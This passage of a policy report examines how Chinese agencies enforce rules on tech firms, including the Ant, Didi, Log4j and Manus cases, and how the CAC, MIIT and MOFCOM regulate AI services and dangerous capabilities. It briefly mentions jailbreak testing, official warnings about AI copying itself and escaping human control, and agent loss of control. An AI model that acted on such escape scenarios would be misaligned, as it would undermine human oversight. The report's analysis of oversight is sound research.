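The CAC alone announced the penalty on 21 July 2022, fining Didi 8.026 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) and Didi's chairman and president 1 million yuan each. The company's fine was more than 4% of its annual revenue, close to the 5% maximum under the Personal Information Protection Law, according to Morgan Lewis' *Cyberspace Administration of China Issues Statement on Didi’s $1.2B Fines* (2022). Didi had left the New York exchange the month before. The ban on registering new users lasted about 18 months, until January 2023.

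Webster (2022) notes in *Chinese Authorities Announce $1.2B Fine in DiDi Case, Describe ‘Despicable’ Data Abuses* that Didi reportedly ignored government warnings to delay its listing. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2021 that the CAC had suggested a delay and urged Didi to check its own network security, but had not ordered the company to stop.

The most likely reason is that no agency had clear power to stop the listing. Didi's listed company was registered in the Cayman Islands, and China's securities regulator did not then require such companies to get its approval before listing abroad. The CAC's 2020 review rules mainly covered purchases of equipment and services by operators of critical infrastructure. After the listing, however, the agencies' powers overlapped so much that seven of them could find a reason to inspect the company.

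The government then closed the gap by requiring platform companies that hold personal data on more than a million users to go through a cybersecurity review before listing abroad. The rule, in force since February 2022, lets the CAC intervene before a company lists, when refusing takes much less effort than investigating afterwards.

A clearer power might not have stopped Didi if the company was determined to evade it. In the question-and-answer document that Webster translated, an unnamed CAC official accused Didi of "feigning compliance" and maliciously evading supervision. The official withheld details on national security grounds, so outsiders cannot check the accusation. But ignoring a suggestion is much less risky than defying an order, and Didi's investors were keen for the listing to go ahead.

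### Alibaba Cloud and the Log4j flaw

The third case is much smaller, but of the four it comes closest to involving a dangerous technical capability. Log4j is a free software component that a vast number of programs use to record their activity. In November 2021 Chen Zhaojun, a security engineer at Alibaba Cloud, discovered a flaw in it that let attackers take over other people's computers. Chen reported the flaw on 24 November to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j. According to ZDNet's *Chinese regulators suspend Alibaba Cloud over failure to report Log4j vulnerability*, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) did not receive a report until 9 December, and that report came from a third party.

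Chinese media reported on 22 December that MIIT had suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from a partnership for sharing information about cyber threats. MIIT acted alone, 13 days after it learned of the flaw. The ministry published no statement, according to the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns. The newspaper said that the suspension could hurt Alibaba Cloud's business because membership was a form of official recognition, but that the losses were hard to determine.

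The suspension had a weak legal basis. Cybersecurity Help's *Chinese authorities suspend deal with Alibaba for failing to report Log4j flaw* points out that a regulation introduced that year required companies to report flaws in their own software to MIIT, and Log4j was not Alibaba's product. But MIIT ran the partnership, so it didn't have to prove a breach to withdraw. Alibaba Cloud said it had not at first realised how serious the flaw was, and promised to improve its reporting.

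This shows how an agency can pressure a firm without a fine, a hearing or any other ministry's consent. It also shows the weakness of relying on firms to report software flaws. The responsible ministry apparently did not learn of one of the worst flaws in years until 15 days after a Chinese company did.

### Manus

Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as coding and market research with little supervision. Engineers in China developed it, but in mid-2025 the company moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore. On 29 December 2025, Manus announced that Meta was buying the company. The press put the price at $2 billion or more.

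The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) was the first agency to respond in public. On 8 January 2026 it said it would work with other departments to assess whether the deal complied with rules on export controls, technology transfer, outbound investment, data transfers and cross-border mergers. The *China Bulletin* (2026) of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, cites a later Bloomberg report that the inquiry had widened to tax and currency flows.

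The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) then became more prominent. In March it summoned two of Manus's founders to Beijing and questioned them about possible breaches of foreign investment rules. Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) summarises a Financial Times report that officials then told them they could not leave China. On 27 April an office within the NDRC prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to undo it. The office used the 2020 rules on security reviews of foreign investment and gave no public reasons. China's Foreign Investment Law allows no appeal against such a decision.

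Geopolitechs' *NDRC's Manus Decision and China's CFIUS* notes that many lawyers and policy analysts had expected China to use MOFCOM's export controls in the Manus case. A legal analysis published by Chambers suggests these might have been a poor fit for the case, because the export catalogue entry that seemed most relevant to AI covered some language technologies only if they were specifically designed for Chinese or for minority languages. The security review was much broader, because it could cover "indirect" foreign investment and the NDRC could treat Manus as a project with roots in China regardless of where its owner was registered.

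It was unclear whether China could enforce the order. Trivium China's *China blocks Meta’s Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review* noted in April that neither Manus nor Meta was in China. But the government had leverage over both companies, because Manus's founders could not leave China and Meta had earned $18 billion from Chinese advertisers in 2024.

Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus by June, according to *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026). On 11 August, Manus announced that it would become independent again. Caixin's *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus* (2026) cites people close to the company as saying that its earlier shareholders, including Tencent, had bought Manus back for $2 billion. TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) reports that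 the founders were running it again by September.

Some of the effects will be permanent. Manus said it would delete certain users' data from the period of Meta's ownership, but engineers at the two companies will keep what they learned from each other.

### Whether division delayed action

The agencies took years to act publicly over Alibaba's exclusive dealing and Didi's data practices, but less than a month over the other two matters:

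| Matter | Conduct or deal began | First public step | Main penalty or order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's exclusive dealing | 2015 | 24 December 2020 | 10 April 2021 |
| Didi's data practices | June 2015 | 2 July 2021 | 21 July 2022 |
| Alibaba Cloud's late report | 24 November 2021 | 22 December 2021 | Same day |
| Meta's purchase of Manus | 29 December 2025 | 8 January 2026 | 27 April 2026 |

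Both long waits began in 2015. The timing of the laws explains part of Didi's wait, since the Cybersecurity Law took effect only in 2017 and the two data laws the CAC also cited took effect after the investigation had begun. But it doesn't explain the other wait, because the Anti-Monopoly Law had been in force since 2008.

Divided authority is a poor explanation for the delay in Alibaba's case. Exclusive dealing does not involve prices, so until 2018 it clearly belonged to one agency, the State Administration for Industry and Commerce, and after that to SAMR. The older agency was cautious with Alibaba and, despite its authority, apparently lacked the political strength to act. In January 2015 it published a critical report on fake goods and other problems on the company's platforms, and explained that it had held the report back to avoid disrupting Alibaba's share listing in 2014. Alibaba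 threatened a formal complaint, and the agency quickly took the report down.

Divided authority mattered more in the two share offerings. The securities regulator cleared Ant's listing even though the central bank and the banking regulator were worried about the company's lending, and those two agencies stepped in only at the last moment. In Didi's case, the agency that had concerns had no clear power over the listing. Both times, the authorities moved fast after a long period in which nobody had dealt with the risk as a whole. Critics of divided authority would expect roughly this pattern, but Chinese leaders also wanted internet finance to grow during those years, which would have made a single regulator hesitate too.

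In the Manus case, having several agencies seems to have helped. If only MOFCOM had had authority over the deal, the outcome might have depended on whether Manus's software fell under a narrow catalogue entry. But the NDRC had power over the same deal on separate grounds. Defenders of overlapping authority have this kind of backup in mind. It worked partly because the NDRC and MOFCOM already jointly led the security review mechanism, whose office can issue a final order.

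### Signals from the top

The best evidence of a political signal comes from the Ant and Manus cases, but it rests on anonymous sources in both. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2020 that Xi Jinping had personally decided to halt Ant's listing. The Financial Times reported that the National Security Commission, which Xi leads, had judged the Manus deal a "conspiratorial" attempt to hollow out China's technology base. According to *Inside China's probe of Meta's 'conspiratorial' $2bn Manus deal*, OODA Loop's summary of the report, the commission reached this view shortly after the deal was announced, and several agencies then mobilised. The report's sources were two people who learned of the judgement later, so the exact order of events is uncertain.

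On 11 December 2020 the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, publicly called for stronger antitrust enforcement and an end to the "disorderly expansion of capital". SAMR raided Alibaba 13 days later. But SAMR had evidently wanted to do more about internet companies for some time. It had proposed adding them to the Anti-Monopoly Law in January 2020, months before Ma's speech, and had published draft antitrust guidelines for online platforms in November. The leaders' statement probably gave it the confidence to move against the most powerful company in the industry.

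It is less clear whether the CAC acted against Didi on a signal from above. On 6 July 2021 the Party and the government jointly called for closer supervision of Chinese companies listed abroad, but the CAC had begun its review four days earlier. It may have had private instructions, or it may have acted on its own after Didi disregarded its advice. There is no evidence that MIIT needed a signal to suspend Alibaba Cloud, although by December 2021 any official could see that punishing an Alibaba company was politically safe.

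In these cases, top leaders appear to have been more involved in larger actions, which also involved more agencies. A ministry could suspend a partnership by itself, but several agencies and, reportedly, Xi were involved in stopping a $34 billion listing and an American takeover. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that agencies can use their independent powers to handle small matters alone, while the largest cases still depend on leaders' attention.

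### Whether agencies competed to punish

If officials were trying to look tough, agencies should have rushed to punish the same firms. Agencies did rush to act. Besides the cases above, SAMR fined the food delivery company Meituan 3.44 billion yuan in October 2021, and the education authorities and other departments all but shut down for-profit school tutoring that summer. Within 14 months of Ant's failed listing, financial regulators, SAMR and MIIT had each taken action against Alibaba or its affiliate.

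However, the agencies punished different conduct. SAMR dealt with exclusive contracts, the financial regulators with lending and payments, and MIIT with a late security report. Chinese law also forbids agencies from fining a company twice for the same violation, which limits how far rival agencies can add to each other's fines. Seven agencies inspected Didi, but only the CAC announced a fine. Judging by the public record, the agencies appear to have been dividing the work of a campaign more than competing with each other, although an inspection by seven agencies can frighten investors even if six of them find no violations.

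Agencies gained from taking part in these cases. The CAC had mainly regulated online content and data, but after Didi it acquired a formal role in foreign listings. Before Manus, the NDRC had never publicly used its security review to block a foreign investment in Chinese AI. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Beijing also ordered another AI company, MiroMind, not to relocate and gave similar warnings to the developers Moonshot and StepFun. Succeeding against one firm seems to make an agency's power more credible to other firms.

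Some officials worried that aggressive measures over Manus would discourage the technology sector, according to OODA Loop's summary. Deng's *Despite blocking Meta’s Manus deal, China says ‘door open’* reports that after the decision, an NDRC spokesman denied that the agency had ever required Chinese technology firms to refuse foreign investment. As an economic planning agency, the NDRC has to reassure investors as well as discipline firms, and that may have restrained it.

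### Compliance after the easing

The government began to ease the crackdown in March 2022. Vice Premier Liu He chaired a meeting at which officials called on regulators to finish "rectifying" the large platforms as soon as possible, and Hong Kong's main index of technology shares rose by more than 20% that day. This began the swing back towards growth that Zhang describes. The fines on Didi and Ant came later, but they mostly closed old cases. Alibaba's New York shares rose about 8% on the day of Ant's fine, because investors took it to mean the crackdown was over.

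Some of the changes at these firms lasted. Didi stayed off the New York exchange, Ma did not take back control of Ant, and Ant did not revive its listing in the two years after its fine. These changes were easy to verify and hard to reverse quietly. Ongoing conduct is harder to check. In August 2024, SAMR announced that Alibaba had completed its three years of supervision and had fully stopped exclusive dealing. This finding is encouraging because most of those three years fell after the easing began. But SAMR was judging its own penalty at a time when leaders wanted to restore business confidence, and merchants who still felt pressure to favor Alibaba might not have said so.

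For AI, this suggests that a one-off structural order, such as a ban on a sale, would be easier to maintain when the political mood changes than a duty to keep a model safe. A developer could gradually relax its safeguards, and only an agency that kept testing the model would notice.

### The cases nobody hears about

All of these cases are well known because an agency acted, so they cannot show how often Chinese agencies leave powerful firms unpunished. The published decisions would look the same whether officials had overlooked one similar breach or forty. The investigation of China's state telecoms operators, which ended without an announced fine, is known only because state television reported it in 2011.

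The cases also involve different kinds of harm from those an advanced model could cause. They concern lending, competition, personal data, a late report and the ownership of a company. Even Manus is a limited guide to how China would treat an AI developer, because it built its agent on Western companies' language models instead of training its own (Crellin, 2026, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*). The NDRC could decide who should own Manus without testing what its software could do.

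Most of the remedies worked because the harm was at least partly reversible. An app store can remove an app, and shareholders can buy back a company seven months after selling it. The release of an open-weight model cannot be undone in this way.

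## How China enforces its rules on AI services

The cases against Ant, Didi and Manus were unusual. Most enforcement against AI companies in China is routine work by one agency, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which clears services before launch, inspects them afterwards and penalises those that break the rules. Nearly all of these rules control content.

### From algorithm filing to public launch

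A company that wants to offer a chatbot in China first has to work out whether the service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", meaning that it could shape public opinion or move people to act together. The phrase is vague, so a cautious company will assume that any chatbot open to the public qualifies.

If it does, the company must file its algorithm with the CAC. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), an overview by lawyers at the firm Han Kun, traces this duty to the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms and the 2023 rules on deep synthesis. Under the deep synthesis rules, both the company that runs a service and the company that supplies the technology must file, so a developer must file even if another company puts its model into an app. The filing describes the algorithm and its uses and includes the company's own risk assessment. The 2022 rules let a company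 file up to ten working days after launch.

The security assessment is more demanding, and the company must finish it before a generative AI service opens to the public. The standards committee TC260 published the technical requirements in 2024, and a national standard based on them followed in 2025. They list 31 risks, including incitement to subversion, discrimination, leaks of trade secrets and inaccurate answers. The 2024 version set numerical tests:

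- Developers sample each source of training data before collecting from it, and reject the source if more than 5% of the sample is illegal or harmful.
- They keep a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks. Testers draw at least 1,000 of these, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable.
- A second bank contains at least 500 questions that the model should refuse. It must refuse at least 95% of those drawn.
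- A third bank contains at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history and religions. It may refuse no more than 5% of those drawn.

The last requirement stops a developer from passing by making its model refuse to discuss politics at all.

A chatbot can give up to 100 bad answers on the 1,000-question test and still pass. The test separates good chatbots from bad ones fairly well: a chatbot whose answers are acceptable 92% of the time has about a 99% chance of passing, while one at 88% has about a 3% chance. But a pass mark that allows this many bad answers may be tolerable for awkward remarks about history and would be alarming for working cyberattacks.

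The company then sends its assessment, test questions and list of blocked keywords to the CAC's office in its province. Provincial officials review the documents and try out the model, and the national CAC makes the final decision. An app that calls an already filed model through an API only has to register with the provincial office. In both cases the app must display the name of the model and its filing or registration number, so anyone can check whether a service is on the CAC's list.

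### Labels and companions

Since September 2025, China has also required labels on AI-generated content. Text, images, audio and video must carry a label that people can notice, and the file must contain a hidden one that identifies the provider. The rules make private companies do much of the inspecting. Social media platforms must look for the hidden label and mark the post as AI-generated if they find it. If they find no label but see signs of AI generation, they must mark the post as suspected AI content. App stores must check an app's labelling before accepting the app.

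Companion services, which simulate a friend or partner, face further duties under rules that took effect on 15 July 2026. According to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, the agencies softened much of the draft. The final rules cover only services that provide "continuous emotional interaction", and exempt tutoring bots and productivity assistants. The draft required a human to take over a conversation when a user was at risk of suicide, but the final version requires companies to take "necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Protection for children became stricter, and companies may not offer minors virtual partners or family members and need a parent's consent for users under 14.

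The December 2025 draft also required a security assessment when a company launched a humanlike service, changed it substantially, or reached one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. AI Safety in China doesn't list these triggers among the changes to the draft, so they were probably kept. The user thresholds are low by Chinese standards, and even a modest start-up could reach them within months.

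### Joint signatures and separate inspectors

The CAC leads on all of these rules, but it has never issued one of them alone:

| Rules | In force since | Signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | CAC, industry ministry (MIIT), police ministry (MPS), market regulator (SAMR) |
| Deep synthesis | January 2023 | CAC, MIIT, MPS |
| Generative AI | August 2023 | CAC and six others |
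| Labelling | September 2025 | CAC, MIIT, MPS, broadcasting regulator |
| Companion services | July 2026 | CAC and four others |

Agencies must agree jointly to issue a rule, but they can enforce it separately. Under the labelling rules, the internet, telecoms, police and broadcasting authorities each handle violations within their own remit. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Notice on Issuing the Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content* (2025) went to the provincial offices of all four. SAMR did not sign the labelling rules, but Loeb & Loeb's *China’s AI-Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025) notes that SAMR finalised the accompanying technical standard with TC260.

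The CAC does most inspections of AI services, and other agencies act on matters close to their usual work. In January 2026 the broadcasting regulator began a campaign against AI-altered versions of classic television dramas and stories about revolutionary heroes. Platforms had removed nearly 29,000 videos by the end of March, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (April 9)* (2026). The police pursue individual users. According to Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*, the police ministry's cybersecurity bureau traced a false story about a celebrity's gambling losses in March 2025 to a man who had written it with an AI tool, and published its findings four days after he wrote it. SAMR published five cases of unfair competition involving AI in February 2026, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026).

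These agencies did not have to wait for the CAC, which somewhat supports the view that independent powers help. But they are weak backups for the CAC, since a broadcasting official looking for distorted television dramas is unlikely to notice that a chatbot has no filing.

Provincial offices of the CAC do much of the daily work, and their methods differ. During a national campaign in 2026, Beijing's office told platforms to improve their detection of banned material, while Shanghai's pushed them to audit themselves, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). Zhejiang's office advised major platforms individually on compliance, and Guangdong's office created a way for several local agencies to coordinate.

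Provincial offices may go easy on local companies, as American state bank examiners did, because Chinese provinces want their AI companies to succeed. In January 2026 the Beijing Municipal Government celebrated that the city had more than 200 filed models, about 30% of the national total (*Beijing Ranks First Nationwide*, 2026). The national CAC has the final say over filings, which guards against this leniency, but there is no such check on the registration of apps that use someone else's model. Nobody seems to have compared how strict the provinces are, and doing so would be hard without something like the American rotation of examiners.

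### The record since 2024

By the end of October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed their filings and 955 apps had registered, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) put the totals at the end of 2025 at 748 and 435. About 50 services a month therefore completed filings in the first ten months of 2026, up from 37 a month in 2025. The filing system doesn't prevent companies from launching AI products in large numbers.

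Most penalties come in campaigns, in which the CAC picks a set of problems and tells its local offices and the platforms to fix them. A 2025 campaign by Shanghai's office targeted unregistered services, unauthorised face and voice cloning, and apps that undress people in photographs (TechNode, 2025). In February 2026 the CAC announced a national action against unlabelled AI content (TechNode, 2026). A larger campaign began in April. Its first phase dealt with unfiled models, weak safety filters, missing labels and the poisoning of training data, according to a CAC notice in Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). The second phase focused on false information, violence, impersonation and harm to minors.

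| Action | AI products dealt with | Accounts penalised | Items removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai, April to June 2025 | About 2,700 AI agents | More than 1,400 | More than 820,000 |
| National labelling action, February 2026 | None reported | 13,421 | More than 543,000 |
| National campaign, first phase, April to July 2026 | More than 14,000 | More than 26,000 | More than 6 million |
| National campaign, second phase, to September 2026 | More than 2,400 | More than 49,000 | More than 5.6 million |

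These figures are weak evidence of how the CAC treats developers. The last two columns count content, most of which platforms delete themselves after the CAC tells them to, and accounts, which mostly belong to people who posted it. The first column is more relevant, but "dealt with" can mean anything from a small correction to a shutdown. Some totals from other actions also include problems unrelated to AI. Yicai Global (2026) reported in May that the CAC had taken down more than 520,000 short videos since January, in a drive against fake and misleading videos of all kinds. A related effort by six platforms covered staged scenes and disguised advertising as well as AI, according to MLex's *China's platforms purge 37,000 noncompliant clips in content labeling crackdown* (2026).

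Even so, the campaigns suggest that many companies were not complying. In the first phase alone, the CAC and its local offices found and dealt with more than six times as many AI products as had completed a filing or registration by October. Many of those products may have broken other rules, though, and some were probably tiny agents that one person had built quickly.

### ByteDance and the size of the penalties

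On 28 April 2026 the CAC announced that three products of ByteDance, one of China's largest technology companies, had failed to label AI-generated content properly. They were the video editor Jianying (the Chinese version of CapCut), Maoxiang, an app for chatting with virtual characters, and Jimeng, which generates images and video. *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the products violated the Cybersecurity Law as well as the rules on labelling and generative AI. Local offices summoned the operators, issued warnings, ordered them to fix the problem and penalised the staff responsible. According to Reuters, the CAC gave no details of these penalties and announced no fine on the company.

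A fine would have made little difference to ByteDance. The generative AI regulation contains no fines, because the agencies removed the ones that were in the draft, so officials have to rely on other laws to impose them. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 raised the maximum fine for failing to deal with banned content from 500,000 yuan to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), though the highest fines apply only when the consequences are especially serious. The amendment also added a clause on AI, but according to AI Safety in China, the clause creates no new binding duties for developers.

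ByteDance's revenue in 2024 was about $155 billion, according to press reports, so it took in the new maximum fine of $1.4 million roughly every five minutes. Didi's fine in 2022 was about 800 times that maximum, because the Personal Information Protection Law ties its maximum fine to a company's revenue. An AI developer therefore risks a far larger fine for mishandling personal data than for leaving labels off its videos.

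The CAC's stronger threat is to remove a product or shut it down. Penalties for refusing to correct a violation range from a warning or fine to removal from app stores or closure, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026). If an app earns 10 million yuan a day, a week's suspension costs it seven times the maximum fine, and some of its users may move permanently to a competitor. In November 2025, the CAC and its local offices removed or shut down some of a batch of apps that had failed to meet AI-content labelling rules, according to MLex's *China moves against mobile apps over lapses in AI-content labeling rules* (2025). It is therefore a little odd that *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin* (Li, 2026) describes the action of February 2026 as the first major one disclosed since labels became mandatory.

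Jianying, Maoxiang and Jimeng do not seem to have faced anything similar. ByteDance may have fixed the labels quickly, leaving no reason to go further, or officials may have been reluctant to suspend products with so many users. The public record fits both explanations, but it shows that the CAC was willing to publicly name a leading AI developer over a fairly minor violation.

### Compliance before any penalty

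Companies often change their products before the CAC acts against them. *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) reported that ByteDance and Alibaba were moving in early July 2026, ten days before the companion rules took effect, to disable the custom humanlike agents in their chatbots Doubao and Qwen. No published penalty had forced either company to do this. They presumably decided that checking thousands of user-built characters would cost more than the feature was worth.

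This is strong evidence that large developers take the rules seriously, but it does not show that the rules work as intended. The final text encourages companion services for purposes such as elderly care, and a company that switches off a whole feature may remove harmless characters along with harmful ones. Of the 133 generative AI services that completed filings in September and October 2026, only one offered humanlike interaction. Other companion services may have filed earlier under a general description, but few companies appear to have been rushing into the market.

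Developers also reported tighter safeguards during the 2026 campaign. According to the CAC's notice on the first phase, Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, built a system to catch users who reveal a harmful aim only after several messages. DeepSeek added checks for malicious samples in its training data, and MiniMax blocked attempts to write viruses and phishing software. MiniMax's measure is close to a capability control because it limits help with cyberattacks. But the notice includes no test results, and companies have a reason to describe their work favourably during a crackdown.

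### Why enforcement is stronger here

Having a clear lead agency seems to help enforcement, because developers know where to file, provincial offices know whose instructions to follow, and no other ministry has to approve a warning. But the CAC was already in charge in early 2024, when Zhang found enforcement lenient, and two years later it was running campaigns against thousands of products. Its position had not changed much, so something else must explain the difference. By then there were new labelling rules, many more AI products were on the market, and leaders had become more confident about Chinese AI.

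The broadcasting regulator's campaign also suggests that the CAC's leadership doesn't fully explain enforcement. The regulator only co-signed the labelling rules, yet it acted on its own against altered dramas. Those videos were easy to find, and some mocked revolutionary heroes, something Chinese officials usually act against without prompting.

Political priority is therefore a strong candidate for the main cause. Control of political content stayed strict even when leaders wanted AI companies to grow, and protecting children has wide public support. But officials also have to be able to find violations. They can spot a missing label if they know what to look for, and they can check an app against the list of filed services in a minute or two. The first phase of the 2026 campaign offers a rough comparison, because the same agency pursued obvious and hidden problems at the same time. It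 dealt with more than 14,000 AI products but removed only nine open-source datasets for breaking the rules. Such datasets may be rare, but they are also much harder to recognise than an app without a filing number.

Researchers can't separate these causes using the published record, because in content control they nearly always occur together. The record is also incomplete. The CAC lists the services that complete a filing but not those it turns away, and nobody knows how many violations it misses.

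The companion rules could better test whether enforcement depends on how visible a violation is. The CAC leads on these rules and protecting minors is a priority, but the harm may develop over months of private conversation, where no inspector or app store will see it. If the CAC penalises companion services for that harm as readily as it penalises missing labels, visibility probably matters less than the record so far suggests.

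## Who controls dangerous AI capabilities in China?

No Chinese agency has a clear, published power to stop a company from releasing an AI model because the model is dangerous. The closest thing is a set of draft export controls from October 2026, and so far companies only have to register under them. Most of the other instruments are advice or proposals:

| Instrument | Owner | Legal force in early December 2026 |
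|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Governance Framework, versions 1.0 to 3.0 (2024–26) | Standards committee TC260, under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Guidance |
| Ethics review measures (March 2026) | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and nine other departments | Binding duty to hold a review |
| Guidelines on AI agents (May 2026) | CAC and other agencies | Guidance |
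| Safety benchmark (begun July 2026) | A research centre under MIIT | None; under construction |
| Risk-control system (September 2026) | No owner yet; the state security minister called for it | None |
| Export controls on AI (October 2026) | Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) | Registration binding; bans and licences in draft |
| Draft AI laws | Legal scholars | None |

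The CAC's security assessment for chatbots is binding too, but it mainly tests content and covers only services open to the public.

### Warnings and guidance

Chinese official documents warned about AI escaping human control well before the current models appeared. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the first version of the Framework, from September 2024, said future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. Version 2.0, released a year later, added that this could follow a sudden leap in intelligence and made preventing loss of control a governing principle. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called the change a "major leap" in the logic of governance, according to China Daily.

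The countermeasures are much vaguer than the warnings. Version 2.0 said that open-source models would make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. A Carnegie Endowment commentary (2025) found Version 2.0's countermeasure unsatisfying because it was only a line about strengthening the assessment of how flaws spread from such models. Version 3.0 includes a separate warning about hacking but is still only advice.

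But advice from TC260 can become compulsory in practice. Developers had to follow its 2024 chatbot test, for example, because the CAC used it to decide which services to clear. When version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework came out, Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argued that the CAC was keeping its influence through annual updates to the framework instead of rushing to write new binding rules. The CAC does not appear to have added a hacking test to its chatbot assessment, but doing so would give it a capability control without a new law.

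The May 2026 guidelines on AI agents are more practical. They tell developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, and they say users should keep the final decision over what an agent does. They also list "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Guidelines of this kind normally carry no penalties of their own, although The Straits Times describes these as requirements, so officials would have to use another law to punish a developer. Chinese standards also allow, but do not require, developers to hire a third party to assess their models.

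MIIT's ethics review is binding, but the first decision falls to a committee that the developer either sets up or pays for. Such a committee might well catch a reckless experiment, but it seems less likely to block the company's main product just before launch.

The ministry's safety benchmark may not help much with dangerous capabilities either. Chen lists its six dimensions as content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. The benchmark will include attempts to "jailbreak" models, or trick them into ignoring their safeguards, which is relevant to misuse. But none of the six dimensions measures how well a model can hack or help someone make a weapon. The benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories. The CAC's content test also covers 31 risks, so MIIT's research centre may have borrowed the list. If so, the two agencies would be measuring much the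 same things.

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control" and called for better measures against loss of control. He also encouraged open source. Webster thinks the speech reflects a tension that the government has not resolved, and adds that "control" in Chinese politics means more than preventing an AI from going rogue.

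China Daily reports that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, was more specific in September, calling for closer coordination among departments, stronger security reviews, a platform to monitor AI risks and give early warning, and faster work on laws covering both AI research and AI use. This is decent evidence that a senior insider thinks the agencies coordinate too little, but Chen also had another reason to call for these changes, since they would probably give the ministry a larger role.

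### What the export draft covers

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. The official text, MOFCOM's Announcement No. 48 (2026), gives the Foreign Trade Law and the regulations on technology trade as the legal basis. Companies may not export a prohibited technology at all, and they need a licence to export a restricted one.

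The prohibited list includes AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, models trained on China's "core data" (the most sensitive legal category), and high-performance agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. The restricted list includes AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities and models trained on "important data" (one category lower). It also covers some chip designs and voiceprint recognition, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

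The core technology of a large model would be restricted if the model met any one of three conditions, as Rong (2026) explains in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*:

- Training it took at least 10²⁶ computing operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- Its abilities rank among the top ten in the world.

The first condition probably matters least for now. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per active parameter for every token (word or part of a word) in the training data. Suppose a model uses 50 billion of its parameters at a time and trains on 30 trillion tokens. It needs

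6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ operations,

which is less than a tenth of the threshold. Size and ranking catch more. Rong puts Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 above 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten.

Separate thresholds apply to agents. One covers planning technology that can divide a task into at least 20 steps with at least 80% accuracy and achieve at least 90% success on individual steps. If the steps fail independently, an agent that only just meets this threshold will complete all 20 only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). Other thresholds cover teams of at least 60 agents working at once and agents that can use at least 200 outside tools.

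The exemptions narrow the draft's scope considerably. The draft does not cover technology already public through open-source release or academic papers, so the published weights of Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro are outside it. ERNIE 5.0 is a closed model, so this exemption does not apply to it. Online access to restricted models is also exempt.

A new open-source release of restricted technology would need a licence, but the licence would be automatic. MOFCOM's spokesperson said companies could basically export as soon as they applied, according to Xinhua. The automatic licence also covers Chinese companies' own data centres abroad, joint research using foreign resources and chip production overseas. Installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers would generally require an ordinary licence.

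A developer could therefore publish its model weights with less scrutiny than it would face for installing them for one foreign customer. This makes sense for a government that wants Chinese models to spread but does not want foreign companies to buy the technology behind them, as Meta tried to do with Manus. For safety, public release should get more scrutiny, because officials can check a single customer and demand conditions in the contract, but they cannot do this for everyone who downloads the weights.

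### Registration and the wait for a final list

The registration duty took effect on the day of the announcement and applies until the final catalogue comes into force. An exporter must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or lets it pass to a foreign owner. The duty also covers exports already under way, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). The main items an exporter must report are the two parties, the technology's destination and intended use, and the value of the deal. The announcement does not list safety tests or safeguards among these main items.

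DeepSeek and MiniMax had both registered by 22 October and had gone on to complete open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a post by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes the account's assurance that AI companies can continue to commercialise their products "as usual".

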